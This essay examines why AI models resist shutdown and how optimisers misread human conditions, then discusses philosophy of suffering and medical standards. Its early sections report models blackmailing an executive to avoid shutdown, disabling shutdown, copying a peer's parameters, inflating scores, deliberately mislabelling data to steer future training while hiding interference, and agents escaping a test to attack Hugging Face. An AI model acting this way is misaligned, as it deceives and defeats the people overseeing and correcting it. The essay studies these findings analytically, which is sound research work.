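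Boudry proposes giving AI systems only conditional goals, which they pursue while running and subject to further instructions, and giving no reward for resisting shutdown. He points out that a chess program does not resist when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Palisade's tests partly support the proposal, since a written rule stopped most models from resisting shutdown. They also count against his claim that today's language models are indifferent to interruption, which is true of a chatbot between messages but not of every agent in the middle of a job.

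### The blackmail experiment

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude worked as an email agent at a fictional company. It learned from messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran the scenario on 16 models from several companies. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

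In that version, the company's new direction conflicted with the goal Anthropic had given the model, so blackmail could have been a means to that goal. Anthropic therefore removed the assigned goal and told the models that the replacement system would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the executive. Some wrote that they didn't trust the description of the new system. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it, or that self-preservation was critical.

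This is stronger evidence against means-end reasoning than anything in the maths tests, because a replacement with the same priorities should be able to do the work. Ambiguity is not a good explanation either, since no reading of an email agent's duties includes blackmail. The main remaining explanations are a survival drive and imitation.

Boudry attributes the model's behaviour to imitation. He says every detail in the scenario pointed to blackmail, and colleagues lamented the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. Readers would expect a novelist who gave a character a secret, a deadline and an enemy to use them. Boudry would have been surprised if the model had not produced a desperate attempt to save its "life".

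Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. So the model was not simply playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model that has learned how desperate people behave could reproduce their behaviour most faithfully when nothing reminds it that it is being watched.

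A later Google DeepMind study, published in March 2026, found that models schemed to preserve themselves largely when prompts stressed how important it was to achieve the goal (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, the risk fell almost to zero, and the researchers noted that businesses rarely write prompts of that kind. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that most models used blackmail without any assigned goal. The difference may lie in the rest of the scenario, since a prompt can be dramatic without mentioning a goal. Neither result suggests a drive that operates consistently across settings.

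Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests. Better training could have removed the behaviour, whatever its cause, or newer models could have learned to recognise a famous test. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about why the older models misbehaved.

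Heylighen considers a similar case in which a model blackmails a manager to save its user's job. He expects guardrails (training to refuse unethical actions) to prevent such obvious offences. If models blackmailed as often to save a person's job as to save themselves, self-preservation would not explain the blackmail.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tried a similar comparison, with a second AI in place of the employee. They invented a company in which one model had to assess another model's work or manage the files containing the other model's parameters. If the first model did its job faithfully, the other would be shut down. The researchers' prompt did not instruct the first model to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that it did not stress the importance of the task either.

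*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the resulting paper, reports that all eight models tested, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect the other model. They inflated its scores, interfered with the shutdown or copied its parameters elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected more openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

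A drive for one's own survival does not predict this behaviour. Reasoning about how to achieve the assigned task does not predict it either, because the models sabotaged that task. Ambiguity might explain a generous mark or two, but not secretly copying files. Song's team suggests several possible causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that made the models' idea of harm too broad, or a real motive to preserve. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers on the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity", but Song told Kahn that the team did not know the cause.

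Several of the details are consistent with imitation. Human stories honour people who protect a colleague, and the models were more protective of partners they had worked well with than of uncooperative ones. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash treated its own shutdown as a loss for the other model, which would be left without a partner. Safety training may also have contributed. In Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to help harm others and promises to try to preserve old models' parameters. The document doesn't tell Claude to protect other models, but a model might infer from it that deletion is bad.

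Knowing of a peer also affected whether models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1 per cent when it did not. A constant survival drive should operate with or without a peer, so the 1 per cent rate is good evidence against a strong one in that model. The higher rate with a peer suggests that a relationship in the scenario brought out the behaviour.

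Song's team had not yet tested whether models would scheme to save a human employee from dismissal. If the models did so just as readily, a general aversion to harm or imitation of loyal colleagues would explain the results better than solidarity among AIs.

### Protecting values in later models

A model may also try to preserve a way of behaving, regardless of which system behaves that way. Lynch and colleagues found signs of this when they asked models to label records of another AI's conduct. In each record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because obeying would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The labelling model had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was no.

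The researchers kept the records the same and changed one sentence about what would happen to the labels. In the original version, the answer "no" would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, the answer "yes" would do this, so a truthful label would protect the refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time in the original version and 3 per cent in the reversed one. Claude Mythos Preview's rate fell from 86 to 17 per cent.

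Only the stated consequence changed, so it must have influenced the answers. This influence was explicit in some of the models' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 sometimes described the label as training future versions of itself. This is closer to Bostrom's prediction that a system will protect its goals than to a fear of death, because the choice of label had no effect on whether the labelling model kept running.

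Unclear instructions also contributed to the wrong labels. When Lynch and colleagues defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 86 to 7 per cent, but in most runs it now gave no valid label, usually because it refused. Models from other companies mislabelled much less often, but the researchers had chosen records about issues that Claude models tend to give weight to. Other models might be dishonest about different issues.

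In another of their scenarios, a research agent objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. It also wrote more often than any other model that it might be in a test. This suspicion made little visible difference, since the model hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates do not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

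### Being able to copy and being inclined to

The agents in Masumori and Ikegami's world only had to choose "reproduce" from a list. Their choices may show something about inclination, but not whether a model could set up a working copy of itself on another computer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied that ability by dividing it into smaller skills.

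*RepliBench* (2025) consists of 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering how to obtain money and computing power, get hold of a model's parameters, start a copy elsewhere and keep it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers online and copy weakly protected parameters, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

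The Institute concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, because a model needs all the required skills to copy itself. A model that succeeds at each of four steps with probability 0.8, independently, completes all four only about 41 per cent of the time. By the end of 2025, the Institute reported success rates above 60 per cent for the best models on self-replication tasks, compared with about 5 per cent for models from 2023. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have become more capable since then, so the earlier failures are a poor guide to what current models can't do.

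In these tests, researchers tell the model what to do, so its success shows that it can do the task, not that it would do so without instructions. The experiments on peers come closer to testing inclination, because nobody asked the models to copy anything. Song's team also ran the scenario in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the other model's parameters there too. But it was copying a peer's files rather than its own, and the company was still fictional.

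Nobody has publicly documented a model copying itself unprompted outside a test. Companies now run very large numbers of agents with access to computers, so this is some evidence against a widespread drive to reproduce. However, security measures block many attempts and a successful copy might go unnoticed, which weakens this evidence.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was a rare opportunity to see what AI agents would do beyond their developers' control. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

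METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers. Some agents also gave up their own computing environments to pass on information. Together, these findings are good evidence that the group was pursuing success in the test. A group with a strong survival drive might have been expected to put its own safety first.

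Means-end reasoning is therefore the best of the four explanations here. However, the agents had presumably gone through reinforcement learning, so they may have learned to care about scores in general, and not only as a means. This would be a learned drive, but not one for survival. Unclear limits could also have contributed, because a hacking test rewards breaking into computers and an agent might misjudge which ones it is allowed to attack. Imitation could explain how the agents talked to one another, but it explains the break-in less well, because human writing contains few examples of people breaking into a company to find out how an examiner awards marks.

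This evidence is limited because it comes from a single incident, METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and did, and the test gave the agents a score to think about. Agents on a long task without a grader might behave differently. An agent that cares only about its score could also resist shutdown if being switched off would lower that score.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

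Most of these experiments changed several things at once. A dramatic email, for example, threatens the model, interrupts its work and suggests a storyline. To find out which of these made the model resist, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and see whether it still resisted.

| Change to the experiment | Survival drive | Means-end reasoning | Imitation | Unclear instructions |
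|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has finished its task | Still resists | Stops | Depends on the scene | Stops |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Still resists | Stops | Depends on the scene | May resist |
| A dry maintenance notice replaces the dramatic emails | Still resists | Still resists | Resists less | No change, if the order is equally unclear |
| The prompt says clearly that shutdown comes first | May still resist | Stops if it values orders above the task | Depends on the scene | Stops |

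The method Lynch and colleagues used for labels would make a stronger test of a survival drive. After finishing its work, a model would complete a routine form by choosing A or B. In half the runs, A would lead to the model's deletion and B would do nothing. In the other half, the consequences would be swapped. If the model kept choosing whichever option avoided deletion, its choice would depend on survival and not on the letter, the task or the order to stop. Researchers could then repeat the test, replacing the model's deletion with another model's deletion or an employee's dismissal.

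Experiments on survival behaviour would have to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's blackmail result shows how much that suspicion can matter, and a model may have it without writing it down. It would help to use dull scenarios that resemble ordinary office work, and to look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany the suspicion.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a model could have learned from human writing to avoid deletion even on a routine form. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same text, but removing stories about threatened machines for one of them. If only the model trained with the stories resisted shutdown, the stories would be responsible. Removing every trace of human fear would be much harder, because so much human writing contains it.

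If a model avoided deletion in every setting, even with no task left to finish and no dramatic scenario to prompt it, the distinction between imitation and a drive would matter little in practice. The behaviour would have come from human text, but like hunger in an animal, it would not depend on another goal. No experiment so far has found a model that behaves this consistently.

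## What an optimiser does when a human condition is its problem

A system that accepts shutdown can still harm people if its developers give it a badly described problem to solve. A *problem* is a gap between the present state and a target, and solving it means searching for actions that close the gap. If a room is at 15 degrees and its owner wants it at 20, she can light a fire or shut the window. If the target is a reading of 20 on the thermometer, she can also hold a match under the bulb without warming the room.

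*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes how AI programs traditionally solve problems. Designers give a program a goal criterion, which tests whether a state solves the problem, and a cost function, which adds up the costs of the actions. The program then looks for the sequence of actions that meets the criterion at the lowest total cost. Anything missing from both the criterion and the cost function has no influence on the result. For example, a route planner that counts only travel time will send lorries past a hospital at night if that route is ten seconds faster.

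An optimiser's search can involve people in two ways. They may be obstacles to an unrelated goal, like the person who reaches for the coffee robot's off switch, or their own condition may be the problem, as when a system has to reduce pain on a hospital ward. A system can sometimes avoid people who are obstacles, but it can't leave the patients alone, because the condition it has to change is in their bodies and minds. An empty ward would satisfy the instruction "make sure nobody on this ward is in pain", but a doctor who hears it takes for granted that the patients should still be there afterwards.

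### A worked example

Suppose a system looks after 100 people, 10 of whom suffer at 5 units each, for a total of 50. A treatment would remove 95 per cent of the suffering and leave 2.5 units. Killing everyone would leave 0. If the objective is to minimise total suffering, killing everyone scores better than the treatment, but only because each treated patient would still feel a quarter of a unit, perhaps an occasional headache.

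A designer who noticed this might add a value, v, for each living person:

score = v × (people alive) − (total suffering)

The treatment now scores 100v − 2.5 and killing everyone scores 0, so the treatment scores higher once v exceeds 0.025. But the system could also kill only the ten who suffer, which scores 90v. The treatment beats this option only if 10v is more than 2.5, so v has to exceed 0.25, ten times the first threshold. If the designer was thinking only of extinction and set v at 0.1, the system would kill the ten who suffer and spare the other 90.

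The system could also sedate the ten permanently. They would be alive but feel nothing, so the score would be 100v, 2.5 more than the treatment's score whatever the value of v.

| What the system does | Suffering left | People alive | Score if v = 0 | Score if v = 0.1 | Score if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 100 | −50 | −40 | 50 |
| Treats the ten | 2.5 | 100 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 97.5 |
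| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills the ten | 0 | 90 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Sedates the ten permanently | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The designer could add a second value, v, for each person who is awake. If v exceeded 0.25, the treatment would beat sedation. The system might then find a drug that keeps people awake but indifferent to everything, or it might kill the ten people and replace them with ten healthy ones, since the formula doesn't distinguish between individuals. A high v also rewards adding people. If v is 1, a new person who suffers 0.9 units still raises the score by 0.1, so the system would gain by filling the building with people in constant pain.

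Each patch deals with an option the designer has thought of, and the optimiser then searches among the rest. Russell argues that no designer could list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). The example supports him, but it also shows that the danger depends on what the system can do. A program that can only book appointments can't kill or sedate anyone, however badly its designers chose its objective. It could still remove people from the figures, for instance by striking patients off a waiting list when they don't answer a letter. At present, software is much more likely to "solve" a human condition this way than by killing people.

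A less demanding target, such as "at most 5 units of suffering", leaves nothing to gain from killing once treatment has met it, but killing and sedation meet it too. If sedation takes fewer resources than treatment, a program that minimises resource use will choose sedation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his example of an agent whose goal is to have exactly ten paperclips and which keeps checking that it has them. A system that looks after patients would face similar uncertainty, because a cured patient might relapse. If each of the ten patients has a 2 per cent chance of relapsing, the chance that all of them stay well is only about 82 per cent. A single full relapse would raise the total to 7.25 units and miss the target, and killing the patients would remove that risk.

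### From Midas to the smiling faces

The oldest version of this problem is the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. As Heylighen tells it, Midas wanted wealth and took gold as its measure, but forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. Russell notes that in related stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. Neither Midas's family, once turned to gold, nor the patients in the example could have used a third wish.

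*Superintelligence 12* traces the application to AI back at least to *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 story by the American writer Jack Williamson. His robots have to guard people from harm, an instruction most parents would approve of, so they forbid anything dangerous. When people are unhappy about this, the robots operate on their brains, which is close to the sedation option.

Bostrom calls such outcomes *perverse instantiation*. A system does what someone asked, but the easiest way to do it is one the person didn't foresee and would hate. If the goal is to make people smile, a powerful system might act directly on their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Bostrom argues that such an intelligent system would know what people meant, but that its goal would be to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers had in mind.

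One commenter on the summary answers that if a system can't understand the condition in a request for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world", we have no reason to think it understands the request for paperclips either. This answer works well for instructions to a language model, which has learned from human writing what people usually mean. GPT-4o, for instance, refused to spread tumours when Thorstad made curing cancer its only aim. The answer works less well for a training objective, because the training algorithm only calculates a score and doesn't interpret the objective. The model that Anthropic trained to cheat presumably understood that programmers want working code, but ending the program early still earned the reward.

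Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces began as a reply to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more capable machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, and that such pictures would not fool it.

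Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that a rule can sort the labelled photographs accurately and still count the wrong things as smiles. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Every way of sorting those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, and a set of labelled photographs can rule out only some of these concepts. If the photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile fits them just as well as a rule that doesn't. People reject the molecule immediately because they know why they wanted smiles, which the photographs don't show.

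The concept of suffering has the same gap. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine could study any number of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition. Similarly, a system could not learn from records of patients in pain and patients who have recovered which group a permanently sedated patient belongs to.

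Even a perfect concept of a smile would not make the machine safe. Yudkowsky supposes that the machine counts exactly those expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. When it becomes powerful enough, it tears off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and copies them. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes.

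Heylighen reports the view of Hibbard and others that a machine which mistook smileys for happiness could hardly count as intelligent. Most people probably do think intelligence includes the sense to avoid that mistake, but a system can be very good at raising a foolish measure of success whether or not we call it intelligent. A fairer criticism is that nobody builds general AI systems around a smile detector. The closest current practice is training on users' approval, which has so far led systems to flatter users.

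Russell's best-known medical example comes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the version given by the book-summary service Aibrary, people tell a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, and it decides that the fastest way to test millions of possible cures is to give every living person tumours and run all the trials at once. The goal rules out killing the patients, because that would not produce a cure, but it does not limit who may be made ill in the meantime. The goal "reduce the number of people with cancer to zero" would discourage giving anyone a tumour, but killing everyone would satisfy it.

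The cancer example has a practical flaw as a forecast. If everyone had cancer, there would soon be too few nurses, technicians and power-station workers, and the trials might never finish. A good planner would notice this and might choose a more efficient but no more acceptable plan, such as giving tumours to a million people and keeping the rest healthy enough to work.

### The benevolent world-exploder

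Philosophers have also considered someone who, unlike Midas, really wants what he asks for, which is less suffering. Karl Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that we should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon, because everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally.

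*Negative utilitarianism* is the theory that we should only minimise suffering, and this ruler applies it correctly. He makes the same choice as the system in the worked example does when v is zero. R. N. Smart thought that the theory failed wherever it dealt with ending lives. It would even allow a painful murder, because the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed.

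Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, which would seem to rule out blowing up the world. R. N. Smart argued that we resist even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, a reason that would no longer apply once everyone was dead. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, in a later chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism*, thought it uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense. Popper's political point, that people agree more easily about evils than about goods, survives the objection. A government can act on it without making the reduction of suffering its only aim.

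R. N. Smart's remedy was to count the enjoyment in the lives that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has a similar problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill 100 people who have a balance of 8 units each and replace them with 100 people who have 8.1 units each. The total would rise from 800 to 810, so under this theory the replacement would be right. Philosophers knew this replacement argument by 1984 but have since discussed it much less than the world-exploder. Knutsson finds it more disturbing, because killing to create extra happiness seems more objectionable than killing to prevent something terrible.

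Readers who are not utilitarians may well conclude that both theories are wrong, and Knutsson's comparison is consistent with that conclusion. But it does show that counting happiness would not make an AI's objective safe. Everyone is awake and contented after the replacement, so a designer who had ruled out killing without replacement, sedation and misery would still have allowed it.

Another defence of negative utilitarianism is that killing everyone would rarely minimise suffering in practice. Knutsson collects several reasons. If only humans died, wild animals would take over their land and suffer there. If every sentient creature on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again, as H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins pointed out in 1963. If humanity survived, it might one day relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Anyone who wants less suffering also has strong reasons to cooperate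 with people who want other things.

These reasons would restrain a human fanatic more than a very capable AI. If new life might evolve after an extinction, a system that minimises suffering has a reason to sterilise the planet thoroughly and then keep running for millions of years to prevent life from returning. Its concern about suffering would therefore give it an instrumental reason to survive. The argument for cooperation is more useful, but only while people are strong enough to help or hinder the system.

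A third defence is that people do more good if they follow firm rules, such as a rule against killing, than if they calculate the results of every act. Knutsson rejects this as a defence of either theory, because under each the killing would still be right in the cases where it gave the best result. The idea may be more useful to engineers than to philosophers, because an engineer doesn't need a theory that always gives the right answer, provided that the system reliably follows the rule.

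In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life. He replaces suffering with the frustration of needs. If staying alive is one of a woman's needs, killing her painlessly frustrates it, so the world-exploder does wrong. But someone who is never conceived has no needs to frustrate. Such a theory therefore protects the living much better than it protects the prospect of future generations.

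### Pain as a signal and as a quantity

No animal tries to minimise pain the way the ruler or the system in the example does. Stags fight for mates and are often hurt, and birth is painful for many mammals. An animal that put avoiding pain above everything else would leave few young. Pain is useful as a warning of damage only if it comes when something is wrong. People born unable to feel pain bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, and some die young from injuries they never noticed.

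Heylighen describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximising or minimising one of them. A body regulates its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else, and pain is one way it detects trouble. A toothache, for example, may signal an abscess. Draining the abscess removes both the infection and the pain, while a strong enough painkiller removes only the pain and leaves an infection that may spread. But if a system's objective counts only pain, the painkiller scores as well as the dentist's treatment and probably costs less.

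Natural selection also worked against any animal that escaped pain by dying young. An optimiser built to minimise pain has no such history, so it would treat death as just another way to reduce pain. It might apply the same reasoning to itself. Lacking a survival drive makes such a system easier to switch off, but it could also leave the system without one reason people have for thinking life is worth some pain.

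This contrast doesn't imply that an AI needs to fear death to be safe. Murderers usually fear death too, and it doesn't stop them from killing. People are protected when others give weight to their wish to live, and a system could do that without wishing to live itself. Language models are also trained on many accounts that treat pain as more than a quantity, including those in which marathon runners, mothers and the bereaved explain why they would not have avoided it. The danger is greatest when a designer reduces the problem to a number, which excludes that knowledge from the decision.

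### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In each of these cases, critics can say that the objective left out something important. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that leaves nothing out by mistake and still decides against human existence. It is far better than people at science and moral reasoning, it is altruistic, and it respects human interests and the values people originally gave it. Metzinger assigns no probability to this scenario and offers it only as a tool for thinking.

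The superintelligence studies conscious life and finds that people and animals suffer, and have their wishes frustrated, much more often than they could discover for themselves, and that almost none of them reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience over a lifetime. It also finds that a person in agony feels an urgent need for the state to end and a loss of control over herself, neither of which has an equivalent in joy. Most people already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. The superintelligence infers that people unknowingly rank reducing suffering above increasing happiness.

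The optimiser knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it decides to act benevolently.

The superintelligence can explain why people would object. Metzinger thinks our deepest bias is an *existence bias*, which makes us do almost anything to go on existing, even when it is irrational. He expects humanity to declare war on such a machine immediately. The machine would have no trouble accepting its own end if it saw good reasons for it.

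*Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad and that people should not have children. Metzinger points out that anti-natalists generally do not call for anyone to be killed, so humanity would end peacefully, with a last generation. His machine's respect for those already alive keeps it from the world-exploder's solution. He leaves open what it would do if people went on having children. It might keep arguing with them or make them infertile, but only arguing would respect their interests as they understand them.

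The factual premise is the easiest to doubt, and Metzinger says it might be false. Most people say in surveys that they are fairly satisfied with their lives. Metzinger's machine would attribute this to self-deception, and the philosopher David Benatar has argued that such reports are unreliable. But without them, it is hard to know what to use instead. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them −8. More data would narrow some of these differences, but a superintelligence would still need a rule for weighing a week of toothache against an evening with friends.

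Knutsson says that when he examines his own experience, he finds nothing that deserves to be called positive, and that even at moments of success he mainly feels relief. Other people say they do have positive experiences. He doubts that anyone can settle this, because the disagreement is partly about how to label an experience rather than about data, and more intelligence might not help with that.

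The asymmetry between suffering and happiness is more plausible, but it doesn't lead as far as the argument needs. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and suffering counts k times as much. The balance is

60 − 20k

which is positive as long as k is below 3. Someone who thought suffering twice as important as happiness would still judge this life worth living. To reject it, they would have to give suffering more than three times the weight, or give happiness none. The intuition about urgency doesn't support either of those. Hospitals treat the worst injuries first, and nobody takes this to mean that a town would be better off without inhabitants.

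If almost every life has a negative balance, as the superintelligence believes, an ordinary utilitarian would reach the same conclusion without the asymmetry. If most lives have a positive balance, the argument depends entirely on the asymmetry, and a moderate asymmetry is too weak to support it.

Nobody suffers from not existing, but nobody enjoys it either, so it is odd to say that non-existence is in the best interest of beings who will never have any interests. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good even if no one is there to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Many people share that intuition about a child who would have a short life full of pain, but fewer share it about a child who would have a happy life with some ordinary illnesses.

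The charge of bias is the weakest part of the argument. A compass is biased if it points away from north, but a wish to live has no obvious correct strength. Metzinger denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover, so it can judge our wish to live only by our other values, few of which are as strong. The wish's evolutionary origin doesn't discredit it either, unless we also distrust the urgency of pain, which has the same origin. An animal that ignored a predator for a minute might die, whereas one that missed a meal could find another, so selection would have made alarm more insistent than pleasure, whatever their real importance. One could reply that pain is bad however it evolved, but the same reasoning would make joy good.

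Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, takes the existence bias more seriously than this and believes there are many reasons to give suffering priority, but he objects to the set-up. There is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its designers have to decide what counts as finding out what people value. If the machine infers our values from what we choose, it will never conclude that we are biased in favour of existing, because we keep choosing to exist. If it works out what we would want after more thought and with fewer inconsistencies, there are many ways to remove the inconsistencies, and they give different answers. The anti-natalist conclusion would then depend on choices the designers made, perhaps without noticing. The set-up also considers only how people feel and ignores their life goals. A woman may be glad she spent ten years on a novel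 even if most of the days were unpleasant.

Designers could forbid the machine to treat the wish to live as a bias, but Gloor sees a drawback in that too. People have often been badly wrong about ethics, and a machine that may not question their strongest beliefs cannot correct them. He suggests that people might reasonably accept a surprising conclusion if the machine could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting their design and trusting their own sense that the outcome was unacceptable.

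Even on its own terms, the machine may have a better solution than non-existence. Metzinger describes a second scenario in which the superintelligence uses its knowledge to change our brains, so that our lives have a positive balance or we stop depending on pleasure and pain. People would continue to exist and would suffer less, though wild animals would still suffer. A machine able to do this would need a further reason to prefer an empty planet. Still, some people left in what he calls "choiceless awareness" might see it as liberation, and others as pleasant sedation.

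Gloor prefers this second scenario to universal anti-natalism, provided people with very different values could regard the result as good. He would also want safeguards, because an attempt at utopia that went slightly wrong might cause far more suffering than no attempt. He would not insist on removing all suffering. If some people's idea of a good life includes rock climbing, with its aching muscles and moments of fear, he thinks those who care most about suffering should accept this.

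## Which human conditions count as problems, and what limits the solutions

Before a system can treat a condition as a problem, someone has to choose a *standard*, a view of how a body, a mind or a life should be. A scan can show that a woman of 70 has thinner bones than she had at 30, but whether she ought to have the bones of a 30-year-old depends on the standard. Similarly, a climber's aching muscles would add to any total of suffering, but few climbers would call them a problem.

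People who agree about the facts often disagree about what counts as a problem. Heylighen notes that some people consider drugs, junk food and abortion harmful and others don't, so a machine instructed to avoid harm would have to take sides. People have also disagreed about whether old age, deafness and grief are problems.

### Old age as a diagnosis

The World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases, a list of codes that doctors and governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, which governments approved in 2019, contained a code for "old age", MG2A.

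Campaigners in Latin America objected under the slogan "old age is not a disease". In *Old age and the new ICD-11*, Cano-Gutierrez reports the view of the region's academy of medicine for older persons that the new wording medicalised a stage of life. Two Brazilian specialists, Alexandre Kalache and Carlos André Uehara, worried about death certificates, according to the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *ICD 11 and an argument about old age*. If a man of 85 dies of pneumonia and his doctor writes "old age", the statistics omit the pneumonia, which removes a reason to pay for vaccines. *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11* reports that others feared the code would encourage discrimination.

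The WHO had wanted to recognise that ageing reduces a person's *intrinsic capacity*, meaning all their physical and mental abilities, not to call ageing a disease, according to a commentary in Fight Aging!'s *Commentary on Old Age in the International Classification of Diseases* (2022). The campaign group Longevity for All defended the code for old age because it would attract money for research into the ill health that comes with age. Both sides wanted old people to be healthier but disagreed about whether a diagnosis would help.

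In January 2022 the WHO replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity" (Szasz, *"Old age" no longer a diagnosis as a cause of death*). Longevity for All and the biologist David Sinclair both want medicine to treat ageing. Longevity for All thought the new name served its purposes even better than the old one, but Sinclair complained about it.

The choice of name would greatly affect what a problem-resolving system did with such a list. A woman of 85 who swims every morning is old but may show little decline. Exercise or a new hip can solve decline, but if the problem is being old, the system can solve it only by reversing her ageing or letting her die. Some of the old wording also remains. Find-A-Code's *MG2A Ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity*, which reproduces the 2026 release, marks "old age" as deprecated but still lists "ageing" and "advanced years"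 as synonyms, so a program that matched words in medical records could still count the woman as a case.

### Deafness and grief

Many people who grew up deaf call themselves Deaf, with a capital D, because they belong to a community with its own language and history. They object to the idea that they are defective hearing people. In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration approved cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly, for children as young as two. The National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision the following year. By 2000 it accepted implants as one choice among several, but it still rejected the view that deaf children need fixing.

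Deaf people have reason to distrust proposed solutions to deafness. In 1880 a congress of educators in Milan voted to replace signing with speech in deaf schools, and many schools then punished children for signing. Children who couldn't follow speech often left school with little command of any language, even though the educators thought they were solving a problem.

In 2002 two Deaf women in Maryland drew wide criticism for choosing a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. They wanted a child who would share their language, and they saw deafness as closer to a goal than a problem. A violinist who loses her hearing at 50 is likely to see it very differently. The hardest cases are deaf babies, most of whom have hearing parents. Cochlear implants work best when a child receives them early, so waiting until she can decide for herself also limits her choices.

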